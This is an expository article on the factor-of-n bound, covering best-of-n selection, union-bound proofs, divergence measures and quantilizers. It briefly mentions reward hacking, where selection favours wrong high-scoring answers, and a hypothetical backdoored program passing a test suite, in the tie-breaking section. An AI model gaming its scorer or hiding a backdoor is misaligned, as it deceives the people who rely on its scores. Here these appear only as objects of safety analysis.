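# The factor-of-n bound on how much best-of-n selection can amplify rare harmful outputs

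## Best-of-n selection and the probability of a harmful output

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model generates n candidate answers to a prompt, a separate scorer rates each one, and the user receives the candidate with the highest score. Even if the scorer is badly flawed, selection can raise the probability of any kind of output, including harmful kinds, by at most a factor of n. This limit is called the factor-of-n bound.

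Best-of-n is widely used. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2, which Meta fine-tuned on answers selected by best-of-n. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, which use more computation on each query.

### A language model as a distribution over outputs

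A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until it picks a special end-of-text symbol. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of each pick, including the end symbol. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the end symbol then has probability 0.9, the complete answer has probability 0.009.

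For a fixed prompt, every complete output has its own probability, so *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) can define a language model as a probability distribution over strings. One draw from the distribution is one complete output, from the first token to the end symbol. It may be a single word, a long program or, for a model that acts through tools, the full record of a task, with every action the model took.

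Here, "base model" means the distribution from which the candidates are sampled, including the effect of sampling settings such as temperature. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, so the same network at two temperatures gives two base models, and a harmful output may be more likely under one than the other.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the standard final layer of a language model gives a positive probability to every finite sequence of tokens, except any the operator has excluded outright. These sequences include instructions for a catastrophic act. The probability of such instructions may be so small that nobody would see them in a lifetime of sampling, but it is almost never zero, so safety depends on how small it is.

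### Four drafts and one winner

The scorer ranks the candidates. It can be a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), another language model, a suite of software tests or a person.

Suppose a user asks for a script that frees space on a full disk, and n is 4. The first draft clears temporary files, the second compresses old logs, the third deletes the backups along with the temporary files, and the fourth lists the largest folders and prompts the user to choose which to delete. A reward model scores the drafts 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 (scores taken from a worked example by Lambert), so best-of-4 returns the third draft, which deletes the backups. The base model generated that script by chance, and the reward model only ranked it above the other three.

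In Beirami and colleagues' formal version, the n draws are independent and all come from the same base model for the same prompt. When n is 1, best-of-n is the same as sampling once from the base model.

Scores matter only through their order. Had the reward model given the four drafts 2, 5, 800 and 6, the third would have won all the same. It is therefore convenient to replace an output's score by its rank, written u: the fraction of base-model outputs that score below it. An output with u = 0.99 beats 99% of what the base model generates for that prompt. (Two outputs can tie. The usual convention is to break ties at random.)

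Ranks also show how strongly best-of-n favours high-scoring outputs. Ignoring ties, the winner's rank is below u only if all n draws rank below u, which has probability uⁿ. With four draws, the winner comes from the top quarter of the base model's outputs about 68% of the time, compared with 25% for a single draw. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1%. The behaviour of best-of-n at large n therefore depends on a small fraction of outputs that a scorer's developers will rarely have examined.

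That is a concern because scorers are imperfect. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, for three models, and used a reward model to select the best response at various values of n. The selected response's score kept rising with n, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. Selection had begun to favor answers that scored well for reasons other than being correct, a failure called reward hacking.

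### The harmful class and its base probability

The harmful class is the set of outputs that count as harmful for the question at hand. In the disk example, it might be all scripts that delete backups. In research on chat models, an automatic judge usually determines which outputs are in the class. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives each answer one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counts answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. A different judge or a lower threshold gives a different class, which changes every probability below. The factor-of-n bound holds for any class, as long as the class is the same before and after selection.

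The judge defines which outputs are harmful, while the scorer picks the winner. A scorer may measure only helpfulness or whether an output passes tests, and contain no information about harm.

For a given prompt, the base probability, p, is the chance that a single draw from the base model falls in the harmful class. The same model may have a p of one in ten for one prompt and far below one in a million for another.

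The amplification factor is the probability that the returned output is harmful, divided by p. A factor of 1 means that selection leaves the probability of harm unchanged, and a factor below 1 means that it makes harm rarer. In a toy example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the scorer always ranks the second above the first. Best-of-n returns the first only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 4 that is 1/16, so the first output has an amplification factor of 1/8. The second is returned with probability 15/16, which gives a factor of 1.875, close to the maximum of 2 for an output that starts with probability one half.

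### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The base probability p is the chance that a single draw is harmful. The chance that at least one of n draws is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which grows with every extra draw. The chance that best-of-n returns a harmful draw depends on the scorer, but it cannot exceed the chance that at least one draw is harmful, because best-of-n only returns one of the n draws.

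The table works these out for 16 draws and two values of p, with three imaginary scorers.

| | p = one in a million | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One draw is harmful | 1 in a million | 1% |
| At least one of 16 draws is harmful | just under 16 in a million | 14.9% |
| Returned output is harmful, if the scorer ranks every harmful output above every harmless one | just under 16 in a million | 14.9% |
| Returned output is harmful, if scores have no connection with harm | 1 in a million | 1% |
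| Returned output is harmful, if the scorer ranks every harmful output below every harmless one | 1 in 10⁹⁶ | 1 in 10³² |

Depending only on the scorer, selecting from the same 16 candidates can thus almost never return a harmful output or return one 15 times as often as a single draw. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a pipeline that discards the candidates a safety filter flags and then returns the highest-scoring one that remains. This pipeline can return an unsafe output in two ways: either no safe candidate is left, or the best unsafe candidate outscores the best safe one. In plain best-of-n, the first case requires all n draws to be harmful, so it hardly matters when the harm is rare. That leaves the second case, in which one or two harmful candidates compete on score with the best harmless one.

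The same rule applies to good outcomes. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) observes that when a task has a right answer, best-of-n returns it only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, so sampling a correct answer is not enough.

Published figures on repeated sampling usually give the probability that at least one sample is harmful. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. The model's output distribution therefore includes harmful answers to most of the requests. The study did not select a best answer from each set of samples, so the figures don't measure how likely best-of-n is to return a harmful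 one.

Drawing n candidates for one prompt is different from giving n answers to different users. Angell and colleagues consider a service that handles a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average, one harmful output reaches a user each day (the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, since some days have none and others have several). Users see all million of these answers, whereas best-of-n shows the user one candidate and discards the rest. If the service used best-of-16 for every answer, and p were the same for every query, the daily average could rise from 1 to at most 16.

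### The bound and why it matters

Under the factor-of-n bound, the amplification factor of best-of-n never exceeds n. If a single draw is harmful with probability one in a million and n is 16, the returned output is harmful with probability at most 16 in a million. The bound holds regardless of the scorer's quality. Schweisthal and colleagues give a formula that implies the bound for a single output, assuming no two outputs tie. They write the amplification factor as a sum of n terms, each of which is at most 1 because it is a product of rank probabilities.

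Suppose the highest-scoring output is catastrophic and the base model generates it with a probability of one in a trillion. An optimiser that is free to pick any output returns it every time, because it selects only by score, so the amplification factor is a trillion. Best-of-16 with the same faulty scorer returns it with a probability of at most 16 in a trillion, because it can select the output only when the base model generates it as one of the 16 samples.

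The worry about unconstrained optimisers predates the current use of best-of-n. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it crashes the market. In the paper it announces, Jessica Taylor proposes a remedy called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, and proves a guarantee for it of the same kind as the factor-of-n bound.

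*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, but optimising as hard as possible for the wrong quality may leave only bad apples to choose from. Best-of-n lies between these extremes. It draws n apples at random and the scorer picks one of them, so even a scorer that ranks rotten apples highest can pick the rotten one only if it was drawn.

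However, the bound limits the probability of a harmful output only relative to p, and gives no information about p. A base model that often produces harmful outputs therefore remains dangerous under best-of-n, and a hostile scorer can make it more so. *Embedded Agency* raises this difficulty for quantilizers when it asks where trusted distributions would come from. Finding a trusted distribution is no easier for language models, whose developers do not write down the distribution and can only sample from it.

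The bound also protects less as n grows. Gui and colleagues show that outputs in the top fraction δ of ranks have little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. For a harm with a base probability p of one in a million, 16 draws are far below that point and a million draws reach it. At p = 10%, the bound is uninformative even for 16 draws, because 16 times 10% is more than 1 and no probability can exceed 1. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on both p and n, which Wahi also names as the quantities that govern whether best-of-n will find a rare exploit.

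## Proof of the bound and the conditions for reaching it

Best-of-n can return a harmful output only if the base model generates at least one among the n candidates. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most n times the probability that a single candidate is harmful. How close selection comes to this bound depends on where the scorer ranks the harmful outputs.

### The union bound

Fix a prompt and an output y, and write π(y) for the probability that a single draw from the base model is y. If best-of-n returns y, then candidate 1 was y, or candidate 2 was y, and so on up to candidate n. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. This rule is the union bound. Each of the n events has probability π(y), so

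P(best-of-n returns y) ≤ π(y) + … + π(y) = n × π(y).

The same steps work for the harmful class. Each candidate is harmful with probability p, so the returned output is harmful with probability at most np. Dividing by p gives an amplification factor of at most n.

This calculation does not involve the scorer, so the bound holds regardless of its quality, even if the scorer compares the candidates with one another instead of scoring them separately. The bound would also hold if a malicious person read all n candidates and returned the worst. If p is zero, the probability after selection is also zero because, as Wahi notes, every returned output was sampled from the base model.

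Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the same bound by counting. If a batch of n candidates contains y, best-of-n returns y with probability at most 1, while picking a candidate uniformly at random returns y with probability at least 1/n. Picking at random from a fresh batch is the same as drawing once from the base model, which gives y with probability π(y). Best-of-n therefore returns y with probability at most nπ(y).

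Sriraman and Block use the result to bound the effect of a scorer's mistakes on the win rate of best-of-n, which is the share of comparisons in which its answer beats a single draw from the base model. If a learned scorer disagrees with people's true preferences on a fraction ε of pairs of base-model outputs, the win rate according to the scorer differs from the true win rate by at most nε. With disagreement on 0.1% of pairs and n = 16, the difference is at most 1.6 percentage points.

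### Candidates that depend on one another

The union bound does not require independent candidates. It requires only that each candidate, taken alone, follow the base distribution.

Dependence between candidates can lower or raise the amplification factor. If a caching error makes all n candidates copies of a single draw, selection has no effect and the factor is 1. For the opposite case, suppose all possible outputs are laid along a line of length 1, each covering a stretch as long as its probability, with the harmful outputs side by side. A program picks a random starting point and takes n points spaced 1/n apart, wrapping round at the end of the line. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere, so each candidate follows the base distribution. But if the harmful stretch has length p, less than 1/n, it can contain at most one of the points, so the batch contains a harmful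 output with probability exactly np. If the scorer always ranks a harmful output highest, the amplification factor is exactly n.

The proof fails when candidates do not follow the base distribution, for example when an operator raises the temperature for some candidates or shows the model its earlier attempts. If the candidates have different probabilities of harm, the union bound gives the sum of those probabilities instead of np. With eight candidates at one in a million and eight at one in ten thousand, the limit is 808 in a million, and the second eight contribute 800 of that. Procedures that select again at every step of a task need a separate analysis, because each selection changes what the model generates next.

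The bound holds for every prompt, so it also holds on average over the prompts users send. The average factor may be much smaller than n. If one prompt in a million always produces a harmful output and the rest never do, the average base probability is one in a million, but selection changes nothing, so the factor is 1.

### A tighter limit for independent draws

When the draws are independent, a tighter limit is the chance that at least one is harmful, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is slightly less than np because the union bound counts a batch with several harmful candidates more than once. The two limits compare as follows for a base probability of one in a million.

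| n | Union bound, np | Independent draws, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | Largest possible amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 in a million | 15.9999 in a million | 15.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09995% | 999.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63.2% | about 632,000 |

The two bounds are nearly equal at 16 draws. At a million draws, the union bound is vacuous, but the tighter bound still leaves a 37% chance that no candidate is harmful.

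A scorer that always ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones reaches 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ exactly, so no lower limit can hold for every scorer. For independent draws with n ≥ 2, the factor is therefore always below n, but it can get arbitrarily close to n when p is small enough. Common harms can be amplified less. At p = 10%, the factor can't exceed 10 however large n is, because the probability of selecting a harmful output can't exceed 1.

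The same arithmetic determines how many draws it takes to make rare good outputs more likely. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) describes rejection sampling, a method formalised by John von Neumann in 1951 for sampling from a target distribution using draws from a different one, the base. Suppose no output is more than M times as likely under the target as under the base. The method accepts each draw with probability equal to the ratio of its target probability to its base probability, divided by M. On average it accepts one draw in M, so it needs about M draws to produce one output. Multiplying an output's probability by M thus takes about M draws, and by the union bound no method of choosing among fewer than M draws can do it.

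### The exact distribution

For a known scorer, it is possible to calculate the probability of every output exactly. Beirami and colleagues do this for the case in which no two outputs tie. Let u be the rank of y, and let v be the fraction of base-model outputs that score at or below y, so that v = u + π(y). All n candidates score below y with probability uⁿ, and at or below y with probability vⁿ. Subtracting gives

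P(best-of-n returns y) = vⁿ − uⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues use an example with three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from the lowest-scoring to the highest. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities of 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4%, so the amplification factors are 0.027, 1.08 and 3.44. The top output comes fairly close to the maximum of 4 because it is uncommon and no output scores higher.

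Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper on training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, write the same probability as a product of three quantities:

π(y) × vⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + (u/v) + (u/v)² + … + (u/v)ⁿ⁻¹].

The factor vⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1, and it shrinks quickly as n grows for outputs that many others outrank. The sum in brackets has n terms, none greater than 1, and lies between 1 and n, so the product is at most n × π(y). The sum is close to n when y is unlikely to appear twice in a batch and outranks a sizable share of the other outputs. For the lowest-scoring output, the sum is 1.

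Any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, turns tied scores into a strict ranking, so the formula above still applies. Under Wahi's definition, the output is instead chosen at random from the top-scoring candidates. The formula then gives the total probability of the tied group, where u is the fraction of outputs that score below the group and v is the fraction that score no higher than it. Outputs in the group keep their relative proportions from the base model, so they all have the same amplification factor, (vⁿ − uⁿ)/(v − u).

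The tie-breaking rule can matter for safety. Suppose the scorer is a test suite that half of the base model's programs pass, and that one of the passing programs contains a hidden backdoor. With random tie-breaking, the backdoored program becomes at most twice as likely, however many candidates the model generates. With alphabetical tie-breaking, it could become nearly n times as likely if its first line put it ahead of the other passing programs.

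### How an output's rank sets its factor

Most long outputs have tiny probabilities, so u and v are almost equal and the formula simplifies. For best-of-n to return a rare output y, one of the n candidates must be y, and the other n − 1 must all score lower. There are n positions in which y can appear, each with probability π(y), and the others all score lower with probability uⁿ⁻¹. The total is n × π(y) × uⁿ⁻¹, so the amplification factor of a rare output at rank u is

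n × uⁿ⁻¹.

This ignores batches in which y appears twice, which have little effect when n × π(y) is far below 1. For a class of rare harmful outputs, the amplification factor is the average of n × uⁿ⁻¹ over the class, weighted by base probability.

The table gives the factor at three ranks. The last column gives the break-even rank, below which selection makes a rare output rarer.

| n | Rank 0.9 | Rank 0.99 | Rank 0.999 | Break-even rank |
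|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 0.831 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 37.0 | 90.6 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.04 | 368 | 0.993 |

At n = 100, a harmful output that scores better than 95% of the base model's outputs becomes somewhat rarer after selection. To reach half the maximum factor, it must score better than about 99.3% of them. Increasing n can also make a harmful output rarer. For one that scores better than 99% of outputs, the factor rises from 13.8 at 16 draws to 37.0 at 100, then falls to 0.04 at 1,000 because almost every batch of that size contains something that scores higher.

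If harm is independent of score, harmful outputs are spread evenly over all ranks. The average of n × uⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, so selection has no effect on harm. If harmful outputs are spread evenly over the top half of the ranks, the factor is close to 2 unless n is very small. If they are spread evenly over the top tenth, it rises toward 10 as n grows. A factor near 100 at n = 100 requires nearly all the harmful probability to lie well inside the top 1%.

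Probabilities must still sum to 1 after selection, so the average amplification factor over all the base model's outputs is always 1. Outputs with a factor above n/2 can therefore make up at most a fraction 2/n of the base distribution. A rare harmful class easily fits into that fraction, so mathematics alone cannot rule out the worst case. Experiments are needed to determine whether real scorers rank harmful outputs that high. A limit on amplification also does not remove harm already present in the base model's outputs. Wachi and colleagues make this point about the unsafe outputs that a safety filter lets through.

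### KL divergence and maximum divergence

Research on best-of-n usually describes the effect of selection by a single number, a divergence, which measures how far the distribution of returned outputs has moved from the base model. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each output's amplification factor and average these logarithms over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

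KL = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y)/π(y)],

where P(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A KL divergence of zero means that selection has changed nothing.

The maximum divergence uses the largest amplification factor of any output instead of an average, and equals the logarithm of that factor. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that taking the largest factor over all classes of outputs gives the same result, since no class can have a larger factor than every one of its members. The factor-of-n bound is therefore equivalent to saying that best-of-n has a maximum divergence of at most ln n.

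Both measures are Rényi divergences. Each Rényi divergence has an order, a number that sets how much weight the largest factors receive. The order is 1 for KL divergence and infinite for maximum divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the maximum divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence.

For years, papers on best-of-n stated that its KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper limit. The expression comes from treating ranks as continuous. The winner's rank then has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also its amplification factor, so the KL divergence is the integral

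∫ n × uⁿ⁻¹ × ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) du, taken from 0 to 1,

which works out as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Real outputs are discrete, and each covers a small interval of ranks. Merging the ranks in an interval into one output can only reduce the divergence, or leave it the same.

The reduction can be large. In Beirami and colleagues' example of a model with two equally likely outputs, neither output's probability can more than double, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and δ = one in a billion, that is less than 0.00001 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. In a test with Google's Gemma model, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around n = 20 for prompts such as a question about the capital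 of France.

Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes a finite number of outputs and no ties. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, drops both assumptions. The replacement is a weaker condition: given only the winning score, there must be a random procedure that recovers the right distribution of outputs, and the same procedure must work for single draws from the base model. Random tie-breaking meets this condition, because tied outputs keep their relative proportions. Mroueh also shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs and their scores are distinct and vary continuously, and derives similar limits for other divergences. For the Rényi divergence of order α, the limit is

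[1/(α − 1)] × ln[nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)],

which approaches ln n as α grows.

### Why a KL limit gives little protection against rare harm

The KL limit and the maximum-divergence limit give very different guarantees about rare outputs, even though they always differ by less than one nat. For n = 64, they are about 3.17 and 4.16 nats.

Suppose the base probability of harm is one in a billion and n is 64. The factor-of-n bound limits the probability of returning a harmful output to 64 in a billion, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that one knew only that the KL divergence was at most 3.17 nats. Sort the outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that grouping outcomes never increases a divergence, so the probability h of a harmful output after selection must satisfy

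h × ln(h/p) + (1 − h) × ln[(1 − h)/(1 − p)] ≤ 3.17.

The largest solution is h = 0.176, so a distribution could return a harmful output 17.6% of the time and still satisfy the KL limit. That is almost three million times the highest probability best-of-64 can reach.

The reason is that KL divergence averages logarithms. Raising a probability from one in a billion to 17.6% amplifies it by a factor of 176 million, but the natural logarithm of 176 million is only about 19. That logarithm has a weight of 17.6% in the average, so it contributes 3.33 nats. The harmless outputs, which have become slightly less likely, reduce the total by 0.16 nats.

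Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies training models to imitate their own successful attempts, and compares the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the base model's outputs, of the squared difference between each output's amplification factor and 1. Russo proves that, under a fixed limit on KL, the greatest probability that an action of base probability δ can reach shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/δ), so making a harmful output rarer hardly lowers this maximum. Under a fixed limit on chi-squared, the maximum shrinks in proportion to √δ. The table applies both results to best-of-64, using Mroueh's chi-squared limit of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about 31.25 for n = 64.

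| Base probability of harm | Highest probability under the KL limit alone | Under the chi-squared limit alone | Under the factor-of-n bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.272 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.176 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.129 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Rényi divergences of finite order above 1 also lie between KL divergence and max-divergence. If the divergence of order α is at most D, the harmful outputs' contribution to it is enough to show that h ≤ (eᴰ × p)^((α − 1)/α). The exponent is 0 at order 1, where the bound allows any h up to 1, and approaches 1 as the order grows. For best-of-64 and p = one in a billion, the limit on h is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at order 2 and 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ at order 10. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses the same family to bound how much a rare event's probability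 can change when a model's parameters change.

This difference matters when developers compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn high scores, often with a penalty on KL divergence to keep it near its starting point. A trained model at 3.17 nats may have the same KL divergence as best-of-64, but only best-of-64 has the factor-of-n bound. The trained model may still be safe, but its KL divergence alone is not enough to establish that. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds a related difference for catastrophic Goodhart, a failure in which a model earns very high scores at a low KL divergence without becoming more useful. If extreme scores are rare enough under the base model, best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty may not.

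The same problem arises in copyright research. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that never saw a given copyrighted work. If the maximum divergence between them is at most k bits, the first model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe one to copy the work. Best-of-64 has a maximum divergence of at most 6 bits, and 2⁶ is 64. To get a similar guarantee from KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues add the assumption that the logarithm of the amplification factor stays close to its average, except with some small probability, which they then add to the limit. The distribution that returns harmful outputs 17.6% of the time does not satisfy this assumption. The logarithm averages 3.17 nats, but it is about 19 for harmful outputs and slightly below zero for the rest.

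Beirami and colleagues suggest that their KL limit may help risk-management teams check that a deployed system has not drifted too far from a safe reference model. That is reasonable for common behaviour, but for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe the useful result in their paper is the exact distribution, vⁿ − uⁿ, which never exceeds n × π(y).

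## The quantilizer theorem behind the guarantee

Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers, which MIRI announced in 2015, covers both the probability and the size of the damage. Taylor also identified the selection rule that gives the highest score for a given limit on amplification, and best-of-n nearly matches that rule.

### The definition and the cap

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It sorts the outputs by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to their base probability. MIRI's announcement suggests a base distribution of actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser that can only pick outputs the base distribution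 could have produced.

Q(y) is the probability that the quantilizer picks output y. It equals π(y)/q for outputs above the cut-off and zero for outputs below it. Dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1. If one output straddles the cut-off, it gets the leftover probability.

In the earlier example, the three outputs have base probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from the lowest-scoring to the highest. If q is a quarter, the top output's probability becomes 10% divided by 0.25, which is 40%. The middle output fills the other 15 percentage points of the top quarter, so its probability is 60% and the lowest output's is zero.

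In every case,

Q(y) ≤ π(y)/q.

Outputs above the cut-off reach this limit exactly, and outputs below the cut-off have probability zero. The output that straddles the cut-off has at most π(y) of probability inside the top fraction, so dividing by q gives at most π(y)/q. Carey (2019) states this cap as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* and derives the guarantee from it. Summing the cap over a harmful class shows that a q-quantilizer has an amplification factor of at most 1/q.

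### From the cap to expected cost

Let c(y) be the hidden cost of output y, meaning any damage that the score leaves out. If no hidden cost is negative, multiplying both sides of the cap by c(y) and summing over all outputs gives

Σ Q(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π(y) × c(y).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of a single draw from the base distribution. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows which outputs are costly. Setting c(y) to 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest recovers the earlier limit on the probability of harm.

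The derivation uses only the quantilizer's cap, so it also works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. If a base model's scripts cause an average of 50 cents of hidden damage each, best-of-16 can raise the average to at most $8, whether the damage comes from frequent small errors or from one disaster in a million scripts.

*Embedded Agency* runs the calculation in reverse. An operator who knows the base distribution's average hidden cost can find q by dividing that average by the cost they are willing to accept. With an average of 50 cents and a tolerance of $10, q is 0.05. *Embedded Agency* also notes that the average is hard to estimate. If most of it comes from very rare disasters, a sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be far too low.

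### The highest score under a given cap

Taylor's second result is about how useful the q-quantilizer is. Its expected score is at least as high as that of any other strategy that picks no output more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

The strategy can give each output y a probability of at most π(y)/q. These limits sum to 1/q, while the strategy's probabilities must sum to 1. It maximizes the expected score by giving the highest-scoring output as much probability as its limit allows, then the next highest, until it has assigned all the probability. This order is optimal because moving probability from a higher-scoring output to a lower-scoring one never raises the expected score. The result is the q-quantilizer.

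A strategy that exceeds the cap loses the guarantee on cost. Suppose it picks some output y more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If y is the only output with a hidden cost, the strategy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base cost. Carey applies this to agents that choose a single best action, including agents that maximise a weighted sum of score and similarity to human demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the hidden cost has no guaranteed limit.

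The two results together show how to choose q. Suppose the score of an output is simply its rank, and the base distribution has an average hidden cost of 0.005 on the same scale. The mean rank of a q-quantilizer is 1 − q/2, so its expected score minus its expected hidden cost is at least

1 − q/2 − 0.005/q.

The guarantee is 0.495 at q = 1, rises to its maximum of 0.90 at q = 0.1, and falls back to 0.495 at q = 0.01, where the added possible damage cancels the gain from selection. If the average hidden cost were above 0.5, plain sampling (q = 1) would have the best guarantee.

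The forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that an agent that maximises expected score minus a penalty on maximum divergence is a quantilizer. If the penalty is on KL divergence instead, the agent multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and then rescales. Beirami and colleagues give the same formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The exponential factor has no fixed ceiling, so a faulty scorer that gives one output an enormous score can make it almost certain to appear, however rare it was before. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so the same output becomes at most 1/q times as likely.

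### Redrawing until the score clears a threshold

A language model's operator can build a quantilizer by rejection sampling. The operator first finds the score that a fraction q of the base model's outputs exceed, then draws outputs one at a time until one exceeds that score, and returns it. This procedure accepts every output above the threshold, so those outputs keep their relative proportions from the base model, as the definition requires.

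Each draw passes with probability q, so the procedure needs 1/q draws on average. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore takes about as much compute as best-of-10, although the number of draws varies and exceeds 30 about 4% of the time.

The threshold has to be estimated for each prompt, since a score that is exceptional for a hard question may be ordinary for an easy one. An operator might draw 1,000 outputs for a prompt and use the score of the hundredth best. The true fraction that passes would then usually be between 8% and 12%, which puts the cap between about 8 and 12. But if the operator guesses a threshold meant to pass one output in ten and it passes only one in a thousand, the cap is 1,000. Best-of-n has no threshold to estimate, and its cap depends only on n, which the operator sets.

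### Best-of-n compared with a 1/n-quantilizer

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes drawing 1/q samples and returning the best one as a natural way to build a quantilizer. This is best-of-n with n = 1/q. It has the same cap as a 1/n-quantilizer but picks outputs with different probabilities. In the three-output example, best-of-4 returns the top output 34.4% of the time, while the quantilizer returns it 40% of the time. Best-of-4 also returns the lowest output 0.8% of the time, and the quantilizer never returns it.

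The difference arises because best-of-n is a quantilizer whose fraction changes from batch to batch. Suppose the second-highest of the n draws in a batch has rank t. The winner's rank is then equally likely to be anywhere between t and 1, as if a quantilizer had drawn it from the top fraction 1 − t. That fraction averages 2/(n + 1), which is about 18% for n = 10, compared with a fixed 10% for the 0.1-quantilizer.

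When ties are negligible, the mean rank of the winner is

- n/(n + 1) for best-of-n, and
- 1 − 1/(2n) for a 1/n-quantilizer.

For n = 10, the mean rank is 0.909 for best-of-n and 0.95 for the quantilizer. Best-of-n's win rate according to its own scorer is also 0.909, and Beirami and colleagues prove that this rate can never exceed n/(n + 1). To reach a mean rank of 0.95, best-of-n needs 19 draws, which raises its cap to 19. In general, matching a quantilizer's mean rank takes nearly twice the draws and so nearly doubles the cap.

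The quantilizer achieves a higher score under the same cap, but that does not make it safer. It amplifies every output in the top 1/n by a factor of n, while best-of-n only approaches that factor at the very top. Which method amplifies a rare harm more depends on where the harmful outputs rank, as these factors for n = 10 show.

| Ranks of the harmful outputs | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
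| Spread evenly over all ranks | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over the top tenth | 6.5 | 10 |
| All at the very top | 10 | 10 |

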